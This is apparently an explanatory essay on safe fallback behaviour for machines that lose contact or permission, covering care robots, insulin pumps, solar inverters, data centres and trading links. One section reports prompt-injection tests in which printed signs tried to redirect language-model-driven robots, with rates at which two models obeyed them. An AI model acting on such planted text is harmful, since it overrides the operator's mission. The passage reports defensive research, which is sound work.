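This separation does not hold for drones that are themselves munitions. Many of them cannot land safely, so a drone that loses contact and is not allowed to attack will still come down when its fuel runs out. Its designers have to choose whether it crashes in an empty area, self-destructs harmlessly or lands and leaves explosives on the ground. Each option requires the drone to know its position reliably, which jamming may prevent.

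The military is now trying to buy such machines in large numbers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports plans for a single headquarters to take charge of the services' scattered drone programmes, with initial operations by 1 October 2027. One headquarters could set common lost-link rules, so that an Army drone and a Navy boat can each predict what the other will do in an outage. Common rules could also give thousands of vehicles the same weakness, and an enemy who learned how one responds to jamming would know how to deal with all of them.

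## Robots and insulin pumps, where stopping can injure

A robot that handles people or heavy loads needs separate rules for its permission to work and its motion, much as an armed boat that loses its link needs separate rules for movement and force. If a care robot loses its permission while lifting a patient from a bed to a wheelchair, it should not begin another task, but stopping halfway would leave the patient suspended. An automated insulin pump cannot safely stop for long either, because its wearer needs insulin even when the pump has no glucose reading to set the dose.

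### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, a proposal for supervising robots after their release, summarise them:

- Category 0 removes power at once, and the machine comes to rest without control.
- Category 1 slows the machine under control and then removes power.
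- Category 2 slows the machine under control and keeps the power on.

The category numbers are not a safety ranking. Categories 1 and 2 depend on a working controller, so Category 0 may be the only option if the controller has failed. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a later fault could set them moving again.

A Category 0 stop is usually tolerable for an arm that is bolted to the floor and has an empty gripper, as long as brakes hold the joints when the power goes off. A Category 1 stop takes slightly longer but keeps the arm on its path. If the gripper is moving at 1 m/s and decelerates at 5 m/s², it stops in 0.2 seconds, after travelling 10 cm.

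If a robot loses power while holding a load, whether it drops the load depends on the gripper. A spring-closed gripper keeps its hold without power, while an electromagnet lets go. A box dropped from 1.5 metres hits the floor at about 5.4 metres a second. A Category 1 stop cuts the power once the arm has stopped, so an electromagnet still drops the box unless the arm puts it down first. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on, so the gripper holds the box for as long as the power lasts.

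A walking robot stays upright only by constantly adjusting its joints. If a 60-kilogram robot has its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, cutting the power makes it fall and releases up to 530 joules, about as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 5.4 metres. A Category 2 stop, which leaves the power on, keeps the robot standing, but it may still have to step sideways if somebody bumps into it. If the battery has 600 watt-hours left and balancing uses 300 watts, the charge will run out in two hours, so the robot must sit down before then.

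| Stop | Fixed arm, empty | Arm holding a load | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Usually safe if the joints have brakes | May drop the load | Falls |
| Category 1 | Stops on its path, then loses power | Safe if the gripper holds without power or the arm sets the load down first | Safe if it sits or crouches before the power goes |
| Category 2 | Holds its position, but the motors stay live | Keeps its grip while the power lasts | Stays upright, but needs a working controller and battery |

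ISO, the international standards organisation, has been working on safety requirements for robots that must balance actively. Such a standard has to define what "stopped" means for a machine that must keep moving to stay upright. It also has to cover faults in the balance controller itself, which make both controlled stops unreliable. The only protection left may then be to keep people out of the area where the robot could fall.

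Eide and Holt argue that designers should choose among the three categories based on a risk assessment, with none as the default. They also cite ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, which prohibits using an emergency stop as a substitute for other safeguards. An emergency stop button on a walking robot therefore does not excuse its designer from limiting its speed or keeping bystanders at a distance.

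### Withdrawing permission without stopping the motion

Stopping can do much more harm at one point in a task than at another. Suppose a robot is moving a patient from a bed to a chair, and wrongly continuing causes a loss C of 50. Wrongly stopping causes a loss S of 1 while the patient is still on the bed or already in the chair, but 100 when the patient is between them. Under the earlier rule, the robot should stop at either end of the transfer if p, the chance that continuing is wrong, exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. In the middle, the threshold is 100/150, or about 67%. If p is 10%, the robot should not start the transfer, but it should finish one that is half done.

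*ARC-2* turns this idea into a procedure. Its main concern is robots whose behaviour drifts away from what their safety certificate covers, but the steps suit a robot that has lost contact as well:

1. The robot loses its full permission and switches to a restricted mode.
2. It slows down and keeps only as much autonomy as the current action requires.
3. It continues to a safe intermediate state, for example with the patient back in a supported position or the load on the nearest safe surface.
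4. It requests a handover to a qualified person and reports its condition and the reason.
5. If nobody takes over within a set time, it makes a Category 1 or Category 2 stop.
6. Some dangers, such as a collision or excessive force, may require a Category 0 stop at any point.

The order suits a network partition. The robot can carry out the first three steps with its own equipment, and it puts the patient down before it needs a person. If the request for help never arrives, the stop in step 5 does little harm. A design that requested help first would leave the patient suspended while the robot waited for an answer.

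A robot that loses contact while lifting a patient still needs permission to finish, as does a software agent cut off halfway through a data transfer. If the robot works under a ten-second lease but needs up to 25 seconds to lower the patient, the lease should control only whether it may start a lift. A separate permission, stored on board and lasting at least 25 seconds, should let it complete a lift in progress. Eide and Holt do not set time limits for any of the steps and say that the limits require a study of each task.

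Step 6 is harder to apply. A robot might measure excessive force because the patient has grabbed its arm in fear, and cutting the power could then make it drop the patient. But if the robot's sensors fail so badly that it can no longer tell where the patient is, p may rise above 67%, and it should stop where it is, even mid-transfer. Motors with brakes and a gripper that holds without power would reduce S in that case, and may help more than a better rule for deciding when to stop.

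Eide and Holt also warn that an attacker could force a dangerous stop by falsifying the monitoring signals. They leave open whether the mechanism that withdraws permission needs a formal reliability rating, as other safety functions do. It probably should have one if a false withdrawal can leave someone hanging in a sling. Their proposal is a draft and has not been tested on real or simulated robots, so it rests on their reasoning and existing standards.

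### Emergency actions approved in advance

A fail-closed gateway, like those proposed for software agents, can also leave a robot stuck. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes such a gate for robots that take their plans from a language model. An operator signs a mission that names the robot, the objects, the permitted actions and places, and an expiry time. This gate checks each proposed action against the mission, and a second checks whether the action is physically safe. In the paper's example, a hospital robot has permission to carry medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. A printed notice telling it to go to Station 103 instead cannot change the mission, even if the route there is safe.

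The gate blocks ordinary actions if the mission has expired, the information about the robot's state is old, or the checking software has an error. Chepuri and Srivastava recognise that the robot may still need to act when the gate, the clock or the network is unavailable. They suggest a separate policy that approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping motion, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and requesting human help. Each would be allowed only under narrow conditions.

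The conditions each fallback action depends on matter more than the list of actions. If the delivery robot's mission expires while it is halfway through the doors of a lift, stopping there blocks the lift. The robot therefore needs permission to back out to a marked position, and it has to detect whether somebody is standing behind it. Releasing force frees a trapped hand but may drop a box on somebody's foot. A request for help needs a working link, or at least a loudspeaker and a person nearby.

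In one of Chepuri and Srivastava's early trials, a robot was meant to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery, but nobody had written that condition into the policy. The gate therefore accepted an unwarranted return. After they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action. For an emergency policy, the opposite mistake could be worse, because a gate that required a battery reading from a failed sensor would keep the robot from returning when it had to.

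In tests of its main purpose, the gate rejected all 109 actions outside the mission that two language models proposed during 240 attempts to mislead them. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the false instructions in 23 of 120 trials and Qwen2.5 7B in 86 of 120, and this wide difference supports putting the check outside the model. But the tests involved only proposed actions, without a robot or a simulator, so they provide no evidence that the emergency actions are safe to carry out.

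Attackers can also exploit emergency actions. Chepuri and Srivastava describe an attack in which false warnings keep a robot stopped or send it back to base, but it was not one of the six categories in their live trials. If a printed sign reading "fire, return to base" could activate the emergency policy, anyone could halt the hospital's deliveries by displaying one. The paper's rule that camera text cannot change a mission should also apply to the emergency policy, and only trusted sensors or authorised people should be able to activate it.

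### What happens after the robot has started

Checking an action before it begins does not help much if something goes wrong halfway through. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, observe that a robot often cannot pause a task safely unless the system preserves the task's state. For an arm partway through a lift, that might include its grip, position and the force it is applying. They simulated an arm on a mobile base with a supervising program that checks requests, watches the robot while it works, and can pause it, stop it, reverse its last steps or hand control to a person.

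They compared this with five other arrangements, in 1,000 trials for each combination of method and task. Three of the six show the main differences:

| Arrangement | Unauthorised actions blocked | Unsafe actions that continued | Failures from which the robot recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Two rounds of checks before the action | 96.2% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Checks, monitoring and recovery routines | 96.2% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

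The checks made before an action blocked the same share of unauthorised requests with or without monitoring, but did almost nothing to help a robot already in trouble. Qin and colleagues also removed one part of the full system at a time. Without the recovery routines, the monitor still detected violations about as often, but the share of successful recoveries fell from 93% to 31%. Besides detecting a danger and interrupting the robot, something therefore has to bring the robot into an acceptable state.

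Qin and colleagues report that reversing the last steps succeeded only 53.3% of the time. Some actions, such as inspecting an area, have nothing to reverse, and even the reversible ones failed in about one attempt in ten. They add that on a real robot, a failed reversal often leaves the arm unable to return to a safe pose. The reversal routine can also be wrong for the situation. Their sample description of a grasping skill gives "release and retract" as the way to undo it, which works when the object is resting on a table but not when the arm is holding it over somebody's lap.

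The detection results don't show how well a real monitor would detect violations, because the researchers chose how sensitive the monitor was. In each check, the program detected a violation with a set probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the type of environment. The four types were equally common, so the expected average was 60%. The measured rate was 61.3%, which shows that the program works as intended.

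The most alarming figure, that the monitor detected people coming too close only 24.8% of the time, has a similar explanation. The monitor was built to ignore this signal except in the environment meant to be shared with people, where its sensitivity was apparently 90%. Detecting 90% in a quarter of the trials and none in the rest would give 22.5% overall, close to the measured figure. So the simulated monitor probably detected most people in the shared environment and missed them where the designers had assumed nobody would be. It would not protect a visitor who walked into an area marked as empty.

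### A halt "in a safe state"

European law already allows for the possibility that a stop can be dangerous. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a way to interrupt high-risk AI systems, through a stop button or a similar procedure, that lets the system "come to a halt in a safe state". Eide and Holt read this as requiring a safe halt, not immediate deactivation in every case. That seems right, because the words "in a safe state" would otherwise add nothing.

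The Act does not specify what a safe state is. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of legal powers to halt machines, Perez (2026) finds that the Act also leaves open who may order a suspension, what evidence they need and when the system may resume. Of the forty AI laws, frameworks and other instruments Perez examined, seven contain binding requirements for stopping, and none fully explains what a stop must preserve. A manufacturer could therefore claim that a care robot that freezes in mid-lift complies because a motionless robot is safe. A court might well disagree, but it would be better to define the safe state for each task before the robot goes on sale.

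Perez compares AI systems with older machines that the law has long required people to be able to stop. An escalator is the simplest example. Anybody may press its red button, and stopping is generally safe, although a sudden stop can injure riders. In a chemical plant, an abrupt stop can cause the chemical release it was meant to prevent, so trained operators must shut the plant down in sequence. On a railway, stopping one train affects the others. A care robot is more like the chemical plant than the escalator, even though it may have the same red button.

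Some AI researchers would give a stop command priority over every other goal. Perez describes a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that an ordinary scale of rewards cannot express the rule that disobeying a shutdown command is never acceptable, because the penalty would have to be infinitely large. They propose ranking the command above everything else, but this works only if the system's surroundings can handle the transition to a safe state. If a robot stops while lifting a patient in a sling and no nurse is in the room, the patient is left hanging. The robot can still obey the command absolutely if the command means "put the patient down and then stop".

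None of this justifies making stops slow or hard to trigger in general. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also analysed 1,213 incidents of harm from AI and found no stop in about 80% of them. Incidents of physical harm mainly lacked a technical means to stop the system. Language models classified the incidents, so the percentages are approximate, but they suggest that missing stops are at least as common a problem as harmful ones.

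Interrupting a service can also injure people far from the machine. Suppose an AI agent controls a plant that supplies a town with 1,000 cubic metres of drinking water an hour, and the town's tanks hold 6,000. An abrupt stop harms nobody for six hours. But if the plant takes four hours to restart, the operators have only two hours to decide whether the stop was a mistake. If they take longer, some taps will run dry even if they restart the plant. S is therefore close to zero at first and then rises sharply.

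The operators could instead withdraw the agent's authority and leave the pumps running on fixed settings, controlled by staff or simpler software. This separates permission from motion, as *ARC-2* does for the patient transfer. It fails if the agent has already chosen a dangerous chlorine dose, because the pumps would keep sending that dose to the town. The plant needs a preset dose that is safe without the agent, and enough people who know how to run the plant by hand. Perez similarly recommends fallbacks that do not depend on AI.

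### An insulin pump without its sensor

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use glucose. A pump can supply it through a thin tube under the skin, delivering a small continuous flow, called the basal rate, and larger doses for meals. In an automated system, a sensor measures glucose every few minutes, and a program raises or lowers the flow. If the sensor fails or loses its radio link, the program has no current reading to indicate whether the wearer needs more insulin or less.

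Stopping an insulin pump is dangerous within hours because pumps use fast-acting insulin, which leaves the wearer no long-lasting reserve. Blood glucose rises, and the body begins to break down fat and produce acids, a condition called ketoacidosis that can be fatal.

Holding an insulin pump at its last automated rate can be dangerous, whether that rate was high or low, because the program set it for a temporary situation. If glucose was rising after a meal, the program may have raised the rate far above normal, and keeping it there can cause dangerously low glucose. If glucose was falling, the program may have cut the rate to zero, and holding it there is the same as stopping insulin delivery.

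After a limited time without glucose readings, automated insulin pumps generally return to a basal rate that the wearer and a clinician have programmed. The time limit and exact rules vary between models, and the basal rate varies between people.

The time limit restricts how much harm a wrong dose can do, much as an expiry time does for an AI agent's permission. Let h be the last automated rate and b the preset one, in units of insulin an hour, T the hours before the pump switches over, and F the fall in glucose that one unit eventually causes. Holding the last rate for that time lowers glucose, compared with the preset rate, by about

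(h − b) × T × F.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the preset rate is 0.8 units an hour, the last automated rate was 2.4, and each unit lowers glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre. Holding the automated rate for two hours lowers glucose by 8 more than the preset rate would. A wearer who started at 10 could end up at 2, which is low enough to cause unconsciousness. If the pump switches to the preset rate after 20 minutes, the extra fall is about 1.3. Stopping insulin for an eight-hour night would leave the wearer 6.4 units short and raise glucose by about 16. Real glucose levels would change less evenly, because insulin takes hours to have its full effect and glucose from food is still entering the blood.

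A very short time limit also has a drawback. Radio links to body-worn sensors can drop for a few minutes, and a pump that switched over at every gap would keep cancelling useful adjustments.

The preset rate is safer than the other two defaults, but only if the wearer's needs are close to what they were when somebody programmed it. A fever can raise the need for insulin, and a long run can lower it for the rest of the day. The preset rate also does not adjust for extra insulin that the program delivered just before the sensor failed, which may still be working. And it delivers insulin only if the tube is clear.

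A more cautious fallback would deliver insulin at the preset rate or the recent automated average, whichever is lower. This makes low glucose less likely but allows more high readings. The tradeoff is reasonable for a short outage because low glucose can become an emergency in less than an hour, while a shortage of insulin usually takes several hours. It looks worse over a whole night, particularly if the recent average was close to zero.

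When an insulin pump loses contact with its glucose sensor, it should sound an alarm so the wearer can supply the missing glucose reading with a finger-prick test. But a sleeping wearer may not hear the alarm, and a young child may not be able to respond, so the preset insulin rate may have to be good enough for many hours.

The preset rate may also be long out of date. While the automation works, it corrects the flow every few minutes, so a wearer could go a year without noticing that the preset no longer fits. The pump's records can show the mismatch. A preset of 0.8 units an hour delivers about 19 units a day. If the program has recently averaged 13 units of basal insulin a day with good results, the preset is probably too high, and the wearer and clinician should review it before the sensor fails.

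## Solar inverters that switched off together

A poorly chosen default in an insulin pump harms the person wearing it, but solar inverters share a grid, so when many of them stop at once, they can affect people hundreds of miles away. An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that the grid carries. In North America this current alternates at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz), and the inverter has to match both that frequency and the grid's voltage.

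For years the main American standard required small generators to disconnect when voltage or frequency looked abnormal. The rule guarded against a kind of partition that engineers call an island, a section of the grid that stays live after it is cut off from the rest. For example, a storm may break the line that feeds a street while the rooftop panels keep supplying the houses. A repair crew that believes the line is dead may touch it and be killed. The island's current also drifts out of step with the main grid's, and if an automatic switch then reconnects the two, the surge can damage motors, transformers and the inverters themselves.

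### Detecting an island from local readings

An inverter usually gets no message that the line has broken. It has only the voltage and frequency at its own terminals, and these may hardly change. Suppose the panels supply 100 kilowatts, the inverters hold that output steady with capacity to spare, and the houses' appliances behave like simple heaters. If the houses were drawing L kilowatts before the break, the voltage settles at this fraction of its normal level:

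√(100 / L).

If L was 130, the voltage falls to about 88% of normal. If L was 110, it falls only to 95%, which can also happen on a healthy grid. If L was exactly 100, it does not change. Many inverters therefore also push the frequency slightly up or down and measure how far it moves, which is hardly at all on a large grid but more on an island.

IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, published the first edition of its standard IEEE 1547 in 2003. That edition covered generators of up to about 10 megawatts on local distribution lines. NRECA's *Guide to the IEEE 1547-2018 Standard and Its Impacts on Cooperatives* (2019) explains that the 2003 edition required these generators to stop feeding an island (a section of line cut off from the rest of the grid) within two seconds, or sooner if the utility's switch would reconnect the line before then. The smallest generators also had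 to stop within 0.16 seconds if the frequency fell below 59.3 Hz. The standard did not require any generator to stay on, so an operator could set one to switch off at 59.9 Hz with no delay.

This rule was reasonable at the time. Solar capacity in 2003 was less than 1% of its 2020 level, according to NREL's *Study Sheds Light on New IEEE Standard 1547-2018 Categories* (2020). If a few rooftop systems switched off needlessly, other power stations easily made up the difference, but an undetected island could kill somebody.

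### The Blue Cut fire

By 2016 California had solar plants as large as conventional power stations, and many of their inverters used settings from the 2003 standard. On 16 August the Blue Cut fire started in the Cajon Pass, near five major transmission lines. It caused 15 faults that day, and four of them led to significant losses of solar output. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, described the largest loss in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

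1. At 11:45 the fire caused a short circuit between two conductors of a 500-kilovolt line.
2. Protective equipment cleared the fault in about 42 milliseconds, as it should.
3. The fault briefly lowered the voltage and distorted the current's regular wave over a wide area.
4. Solar plants cut their output by 1,178 megawatts, although none of them had lost its connection to the grid.
5. The frequency of the whole western grid fell to 59.867 Hz and took about seven minutes to recover.

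| Cause | Output lost | Share | What the inverters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread frequency | About 700 MW | 56% | Switched off, typically for five minutes |
| Low voltage | About 450 MW | 36% | Paused, then took about two minutes to return to full output |
| Excess current on the panel side | About 100 MW | 8% | Switched off after starting to pause, for reasons still unknown in 2017 |

The estimates add up to slightly more than the measured total, and the shares are of their sum.

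The inverters in the first row calculated that the frequency had fallen below 57 Hz, but it never came close to that level. A cycle lasts 16.67 milliseconds at 60 Hz and 17.54 at 57 Hz. If a fault suddenly shifts the wave by 0.88 milliseconds, or 19 degrees of a 360-degree cycle, a meter that times a single cycle will read 57 Hz even though the grid's frequency has not changed. These inverters switched off after only 10 milliseconds of such readings.

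Many manufacturers thought NERC's standard for large plants required inverters to switch off instantly at 57 Hz. The standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at that frequency, which NERC meant as permission to disconnect if the equipment needed protection. IEEE had written its standard for small generators on local lines, but large plants also used its settings because electrical codes required their inverters to pass a certification test based on it.

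The inverters that paused had measured the voltage correctly. They stopped supplying current when the voltage fell below 90% of normal, but stayed connected so that they could resume quickly. NERC found that most inverters then in service worked this way.

### Why caution by each device endangered the grid

A grid's frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. Operators keep enough reserve to replace the largest single loss they expect, such as a big power station, but a fault that stops dozens of solar plants can remove more power than the reserve can replace. If the frequency falls too far, automatic equipment cuts off customers to restore the balance.

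NERC's figures for the western grid give a rough way to estimate how far the frequency falls:

lowest frequency = 60 − 1.525 × 0.1 × (megawatts lost / 1,344).

For the 1,178 megawatts lost at 11:45, this gives 59.866 Hz, almost exactly the recorded value. If a single one-megawatt inverter switches off, the frequency falls by about a ten-thousandth of a hertz. A designer who considered only that inverter would estimate S, the loss from wrongly stopping, as close to zero. But S rises when many machines stop together, as it did for the stationary robots.

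NERC and its western counterpart simulated a severe fault on a day of record solar output to find out how bad such an event could be. Voltages fell below 90% at about 7,200 megawatts of inverters. If all of them had switched off, the frequency would have fallen to about 59.37 Hz, low enough to cut off customers. NERC considered this highly unlikely because inverters do not generally switch off at that voltage. If they had only paused and returned to full output within a second, the frequency would have fallen to about 59.84 Hz. NERC therefore recommended that inverters that pause return to full output within five seconds.

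The simulation did not model how rooftop inverters would respond. A frequency of 59.37 Hz is only 0.07 Hz above the level at which the 2003 standard required the smallest generators to switch off within 0.16 seconds. If the frequency had fallen slightly further, rooftop systems could have switched off too, just as the grid ran short of power. EPRI (2021), the power industry's research institute, notes that frequency is similar across an entire interconnected grid, so devices exposed to a large change may all switch off at once. Low voltage from a transmission fault can also affect a very large area.

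### From permission to stop to a duty to stay on

IEEE first loosened its rule in 2014, when an amendment allowed generators to stay on through abnormal voltage and frequency. The 2018 edition requires inverters to ride through defined disturbances by staying connected and, in most cases, continuing to supply power. An inverter must still stop feeding an island within two seconds.

The NRECA guide compares the limits at which a generator must switch off. The 2018 columns show default settings for two of the standard's three performance categories. Category II matches the rules for large plants, and Category III is for grids with a lot of local generation.

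| Disturbance | 2003 | 2018, Category II | 2018, Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low voltage | Below 88% for 2 s | Below 70% for 10 s | Below 88% for 21 s |
| Very low voltage | Below 50% for 0.16 s | Below 45% for 0.16 s | Below 50% for 2 s |
| High voltage | Above 110% for 1 s | Above 110% for 2 s | Above 110% for 13 s |
| Low frequency | Below 59.3 Hz for 0.16 s (smallest generators) | Below 58.5 Hz for 300 s | Below 58.5 Hz for 300 s |

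The standard separately sets how long a generator must stay on before it may switch off. It also requires generators with a three-phase connection to ride through a sudden shift in the wave of up to 20 degrees, slightly more than the 19 degrees that would make a simple meter read 57 Hz.

Generators must also respond gradually when the frequency rises. With the default settings in NERC's *Bulk Power System Reliability Perspectives on the Adoption of IEEE 1547-2018* (2023), a frequency f above 60.036 Hz reduces output by this fraction of the generator's capacity:

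(f − 60.036) / 3.

At 60.336 Hz, each generator reduces its output by a tenth of its capacity. This corrects an oversupply without limiting thousands of devices to either full output or none.

Older inverters can also disrupt a recovering grid when they reconnect, because they all wait about five minutes after an outage and then come back almost together. Amazon's servers overloaded their manager in a similar way, by renewing their leases at once. Under the 2018 edition, generators increase their output over about five minutes, and small ones may instead reconnect after a random delay.

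### Two duties and one reading

Suppose a Category III inverter measures 80% of normal voltage. It should stay on for many seconds if the cause is a distant fault, but it must stop within two seconds if its street has become an island. The 2018 edition says that wrongly detecting an island does not excuse a failure to ride through, so the inverter cannot treat every doubtful reading as an island.

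The wider limits make voltage a less reliable sign of an island. In the street with 100 kilowatts of solar power, the old 88% limit would reveal an island if the houses had been drawing more than about 129 kilowatts, but a 70% limit would reveal one only if they had been drawing more than about 204 kilowatts. The functions that steady a large grid's frequency and voltage can also steady an island's, which counteracts the small pushes that inverters use to detect one.

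The laboratory evidence so far is fairly reassuring. According to NERC's guideline, Sandia National Laboratories found that these functions made islands last roughly three times as long, but none lasted more than two seconds. Sandia also found that inverters might miss an island when they use different detection methods or share it with conventional rotating generators. Engineers have done few field tests with many inverters side by side. The utility and the generator's operator may agree to extend the two-second limit to five seconds, but many utilities consider this unsuitable. Repair crews can reduce the danger by testing and earthing a line before they touch it, so the inverter should not be their only protection.

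The dispute is partly about who should choose the settings. Regional grid operators want inverters to stay on longer, while local utilities want them off sooner to protect crews and the public. IEEE standards are voluntary until a regulator or utility adopts them, and the 2018 edition leaves the settings to whichever body governs connections in each area. NERC expected agreement to take about two years. Once the settings are chosen, each inverter stores them and needs no instructions during a fault.

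New settings do not help much until they are installed. California has required inverters with similar abilities on new local solar systems since September 2017, but NERC expects much of the older equipment to stay in use for decades. In 2017 one manufacturer reported that 40% of its installed inverters would need major changes or replacement to keep supplying current at low voltage.

### The losses continued

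The Blue Cut fire exposed a recurring problem. NERC's 2017 report lists 11 such losses by May of that year, and NERC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another in October 2017, during the Canyon 2 fire. In May 2021 a fault near Odessa, Texas, cut solar output by more than 1,100 megawatts, some of it at plants up to 200 miles away, according to NERC (2021). In 2024 the western grid had four more losses after faults that protective equipment had cleared normally. The largest figure in the overview by WECC, the region's reliability body, is 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power on 25 March.

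These events are weak evidence of whether the 2018 edition works, because they mainly involved large plants on the transmission network, which that edition does not cover. IEEE published a separate standard for those plants, IEEE 2800, in 2022. The events do show how long a bad default can remain in use after engineers have identified it.

A disturbance in Britain in August 2019 is closer to the original problem. About 150 megawatts of small generators switched off because of a sudden shift in the voltage wave, before the disturbance led to automatic power cuts. The generators' protection treated such a shift as a sign that they were in an island, cut off from the main grid. It was set to trip at six degrees, and NERC notes that shifts of that size are not uncommon during faults on a large grid.

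### Data centres that left the grid

Large users of electricity can cause the opposite imbalance. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Because many faults are temporary, automatic switches at both ends tried to restore the line. This fault was permanent, so the line short-circuited six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than 70 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, all of it from data centres, according to NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Data Center Dynamics put the number of sites at 60.

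The data centres had disconnected themselves. During a voltage dip, a data centre runs on batteries and usually returns to the grid moments later. But many also count the dips, and after three within a minute they switch to backup power until somebody reconnects them by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours. Both automatic systems worked as intended, but the data centres counted the line's repeated attempts to recover from one fault as three separate disturbances.

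The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators lowered the voltage by hand. A similar event in the same utility's area on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts. On 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, and about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre demand left the grid. This was the largest such event ever experienced by PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States. About 2,970 megawatts disconnected first as a precaution. This raised the voltage, which led another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect, also as a precaution, about a minute later. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) includes preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility, that one data centre fed power back into the fault, so a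 rule to stay connected still needs an exception for a damaged line.

Switching to backup protects a data centre's expensive computers and has little downside for the owner, so even a small chance of an outage seems to justify it. Most of the harm falls on the rest of the grid, and owners are unlikely to change the setting unless required to. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive and disconnecting too early. He compared them with wind and solar inverters, for which PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines in 2019.

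Texas already has a ride-through standard for large electronic loads. *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the first sites built to it were about to open in November 2026. Cooper, who runs the energy company ON.energy, says these sites prove that firm rules can protect the grid without slowing construction. They may show that developers will build under such rules, but they can't show how they behave in a fault before they open.

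National rules are further behind. On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest of the Virginia events, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit a first set of enforceable standards for data centres and similar loads by the end of the year. The proposals passed their final industry ballot in October (Patel, 2026, *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot*), and NERC sent its proposal to the commission in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The August drafts would require owners and operators to register sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more. The standards would cover connection requirements and the data that engineers need to predict how a site will respond to a fault. PJM does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. Until then,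 a new data centre could meet every national standard and still disconnect from the grid at the third dip, unless its local utility or grid operator requires more.

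## Trading systems and lending protocols that lose contact

A data centre that leaves the grid can run on its own backup power until somebody reconnects it. A trading firm that loses its link to an exchange has no similarly safe way to wait, because its holdings keep gaining or losing value and other traders can still accept any orders it left at the exchange.

When a trader loses its connection, the usual protection is cancel-on-disconnect, in which the exchange withdraws the firm's orders (its offers to buy or sell) but leaves its positions open. A position is what the firm holds as a result of past trades, and the firm can close it only by trading again.

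### How cancel-on-disconnect works

CME, a Chicago company, runs one of the world's largest exchanges for futures, contracts whose value follows the price of something such as oil or a share index. Each trading program that connects to CME sends heartbeats at an interval it chooses. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* explains what happens when the messages stop:

1. If CME receives nothing for longer than the interval, it sends a test request. Any message in reply shows that the link works.
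2. If nothing arrives by the end of the next interval, CME closes the connection.
3. CME then cancels the unfilled futures and options orders that the trader entered through that connection.

With a 30-second interval, orders therefore stay in the market for about a minute after the last message. Cboe, another exchange company, also waits for two silent intervals before cancelling orders, and recommends a five-second interval for firms with good connections. The drawback of a short interval, as with a short lease, is that a brief network stall can remove useful orders. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* states that the purpose is to prevent orders from being "stuck in an unknown state".

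CME exempts orders marked "good till cancelled" or "good till date" from cancellation, because traders intend them to last beyond the day. Cboe lets each firm choose whether to cancel these too. On its Canadian markets, TMX also refuses new orders through the affected connection, according to its *Order Types and Functionality Guide*. This stops a faulty program from reconnecting and trading again.

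CME switches the service on for new users, but firms can switch it off. It does not act if the program logs out properly or if a backup connection takes over. It also cannot cancel orders during a period before the market opens when nobody can, or orders that another trader has already accepted. CME tells customers to check the status of their orders after an unexpected disconnection and to re-enter any they still want.

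An AI agent that trades through such a connection should do the same before it acts again. If it relies on its own record from before the outage, it might re-enter an order that has already gone through and end up with twice the intended position. Similarly, a payment agent can pay twice if it loses contact before the confirmation arrives and then resends the payment. Giving both attempts the same reference number prevents this, but only if the bank checks the number.

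### A cancelled order and an open position

Suppose a trader holds 500 futures, each of which gains or loses $50 for every point the price moves. She has placed a protective order to sell all 500 if the price falls by four points, which should limit her loss to about $100,000. Her link fails, the exchange cancels the protective order, and the price falls 20 points:

500 × $50 × 20 = $500,000.

A service meant to reduce her risk has added about $400,000 to her loss. If she had marked the protective order "good till cancelled", CME would have left it in place. But a surviving order can also do harm. If she phones her broker during the outage and sells the 500 futures, and the price then falls, the order sells another 500 that she does not own, and she loses money if the price recovers.

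The case for cancelling is stronger for a market maker, a firm that continually offers both to buy and to sell. Suppose it has offered to buy 500 of the same futures at 5,000 points when its link fails. The price then falls to 4,980 on bad news, and other traders sell the firm all 500 at 5,000. The firm also loses $500,000, this time because the exchange left its order in place.

A third default would have the exchange reduce the position automatically. Suppose it sells the trader's 500 futures after ten minutes without contact, and the hurried sale costs her two points, or $50,000. She pays this every time, even though the price was perhaps as likely to rise as to fall. The sale limits her worst loss without improving her average result, so it mainly suits a trader whom a larger loss would bankrupt.

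Automatic selling loses much more money when one fault disconnects many traders. If ten traders hold 500 futures each, and each trader's sale lowers the price by another two points, the last one sells 20 points below the starting price and takes the $500,000 loss that automatic selling was supposed to prevent.

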